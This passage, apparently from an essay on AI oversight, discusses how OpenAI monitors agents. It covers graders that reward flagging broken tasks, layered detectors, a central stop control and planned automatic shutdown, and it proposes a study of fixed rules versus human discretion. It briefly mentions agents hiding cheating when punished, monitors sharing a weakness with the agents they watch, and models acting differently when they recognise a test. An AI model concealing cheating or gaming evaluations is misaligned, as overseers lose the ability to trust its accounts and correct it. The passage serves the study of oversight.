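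Punishment can teach agents to hide cheating, much as it teaches workers to hide workarounds. OpenAI is adding graders that reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This resembles James Reason's advice to make compliance more rewarding, and it gives agents something like the maintenance crew's right to send back a bad procedure.

People are also too slow to supervise every step, because an agent can do a great deal in the half hour a person might reasonably take to assess an alert. OpenAI's monitoring therefore starts with detectors that run on every word or fragment a model produces, and passes suspicious cases to other models before a person sees them. A central control can stop a job from producing more output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The company eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. People would then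 use their discretion mainly to set the limits and to investigate after a stop. They would rely heavily on models' accounts of what happened, so if the monitor and the agent it watches shared a weakness, the record could show no problem and give them no reason to look further.

No study seems to have compared fixed rules with expert discretion inside an AI company. Part of the comparison would be easier with agents than with people, because a company can run the same model on the same task thousands of times, with and without a rule. The results might not carry over to real work if models behave differently when they recognise a test. To study human responders, OpenAI could show old cases from its alert records to staff who had not seen them. It could tell half to pause a run if they were still unsure after 30 minutes and let the others decide freely, then count how many dangerous runs each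 group stopped and how many harmless ones it interrupted.
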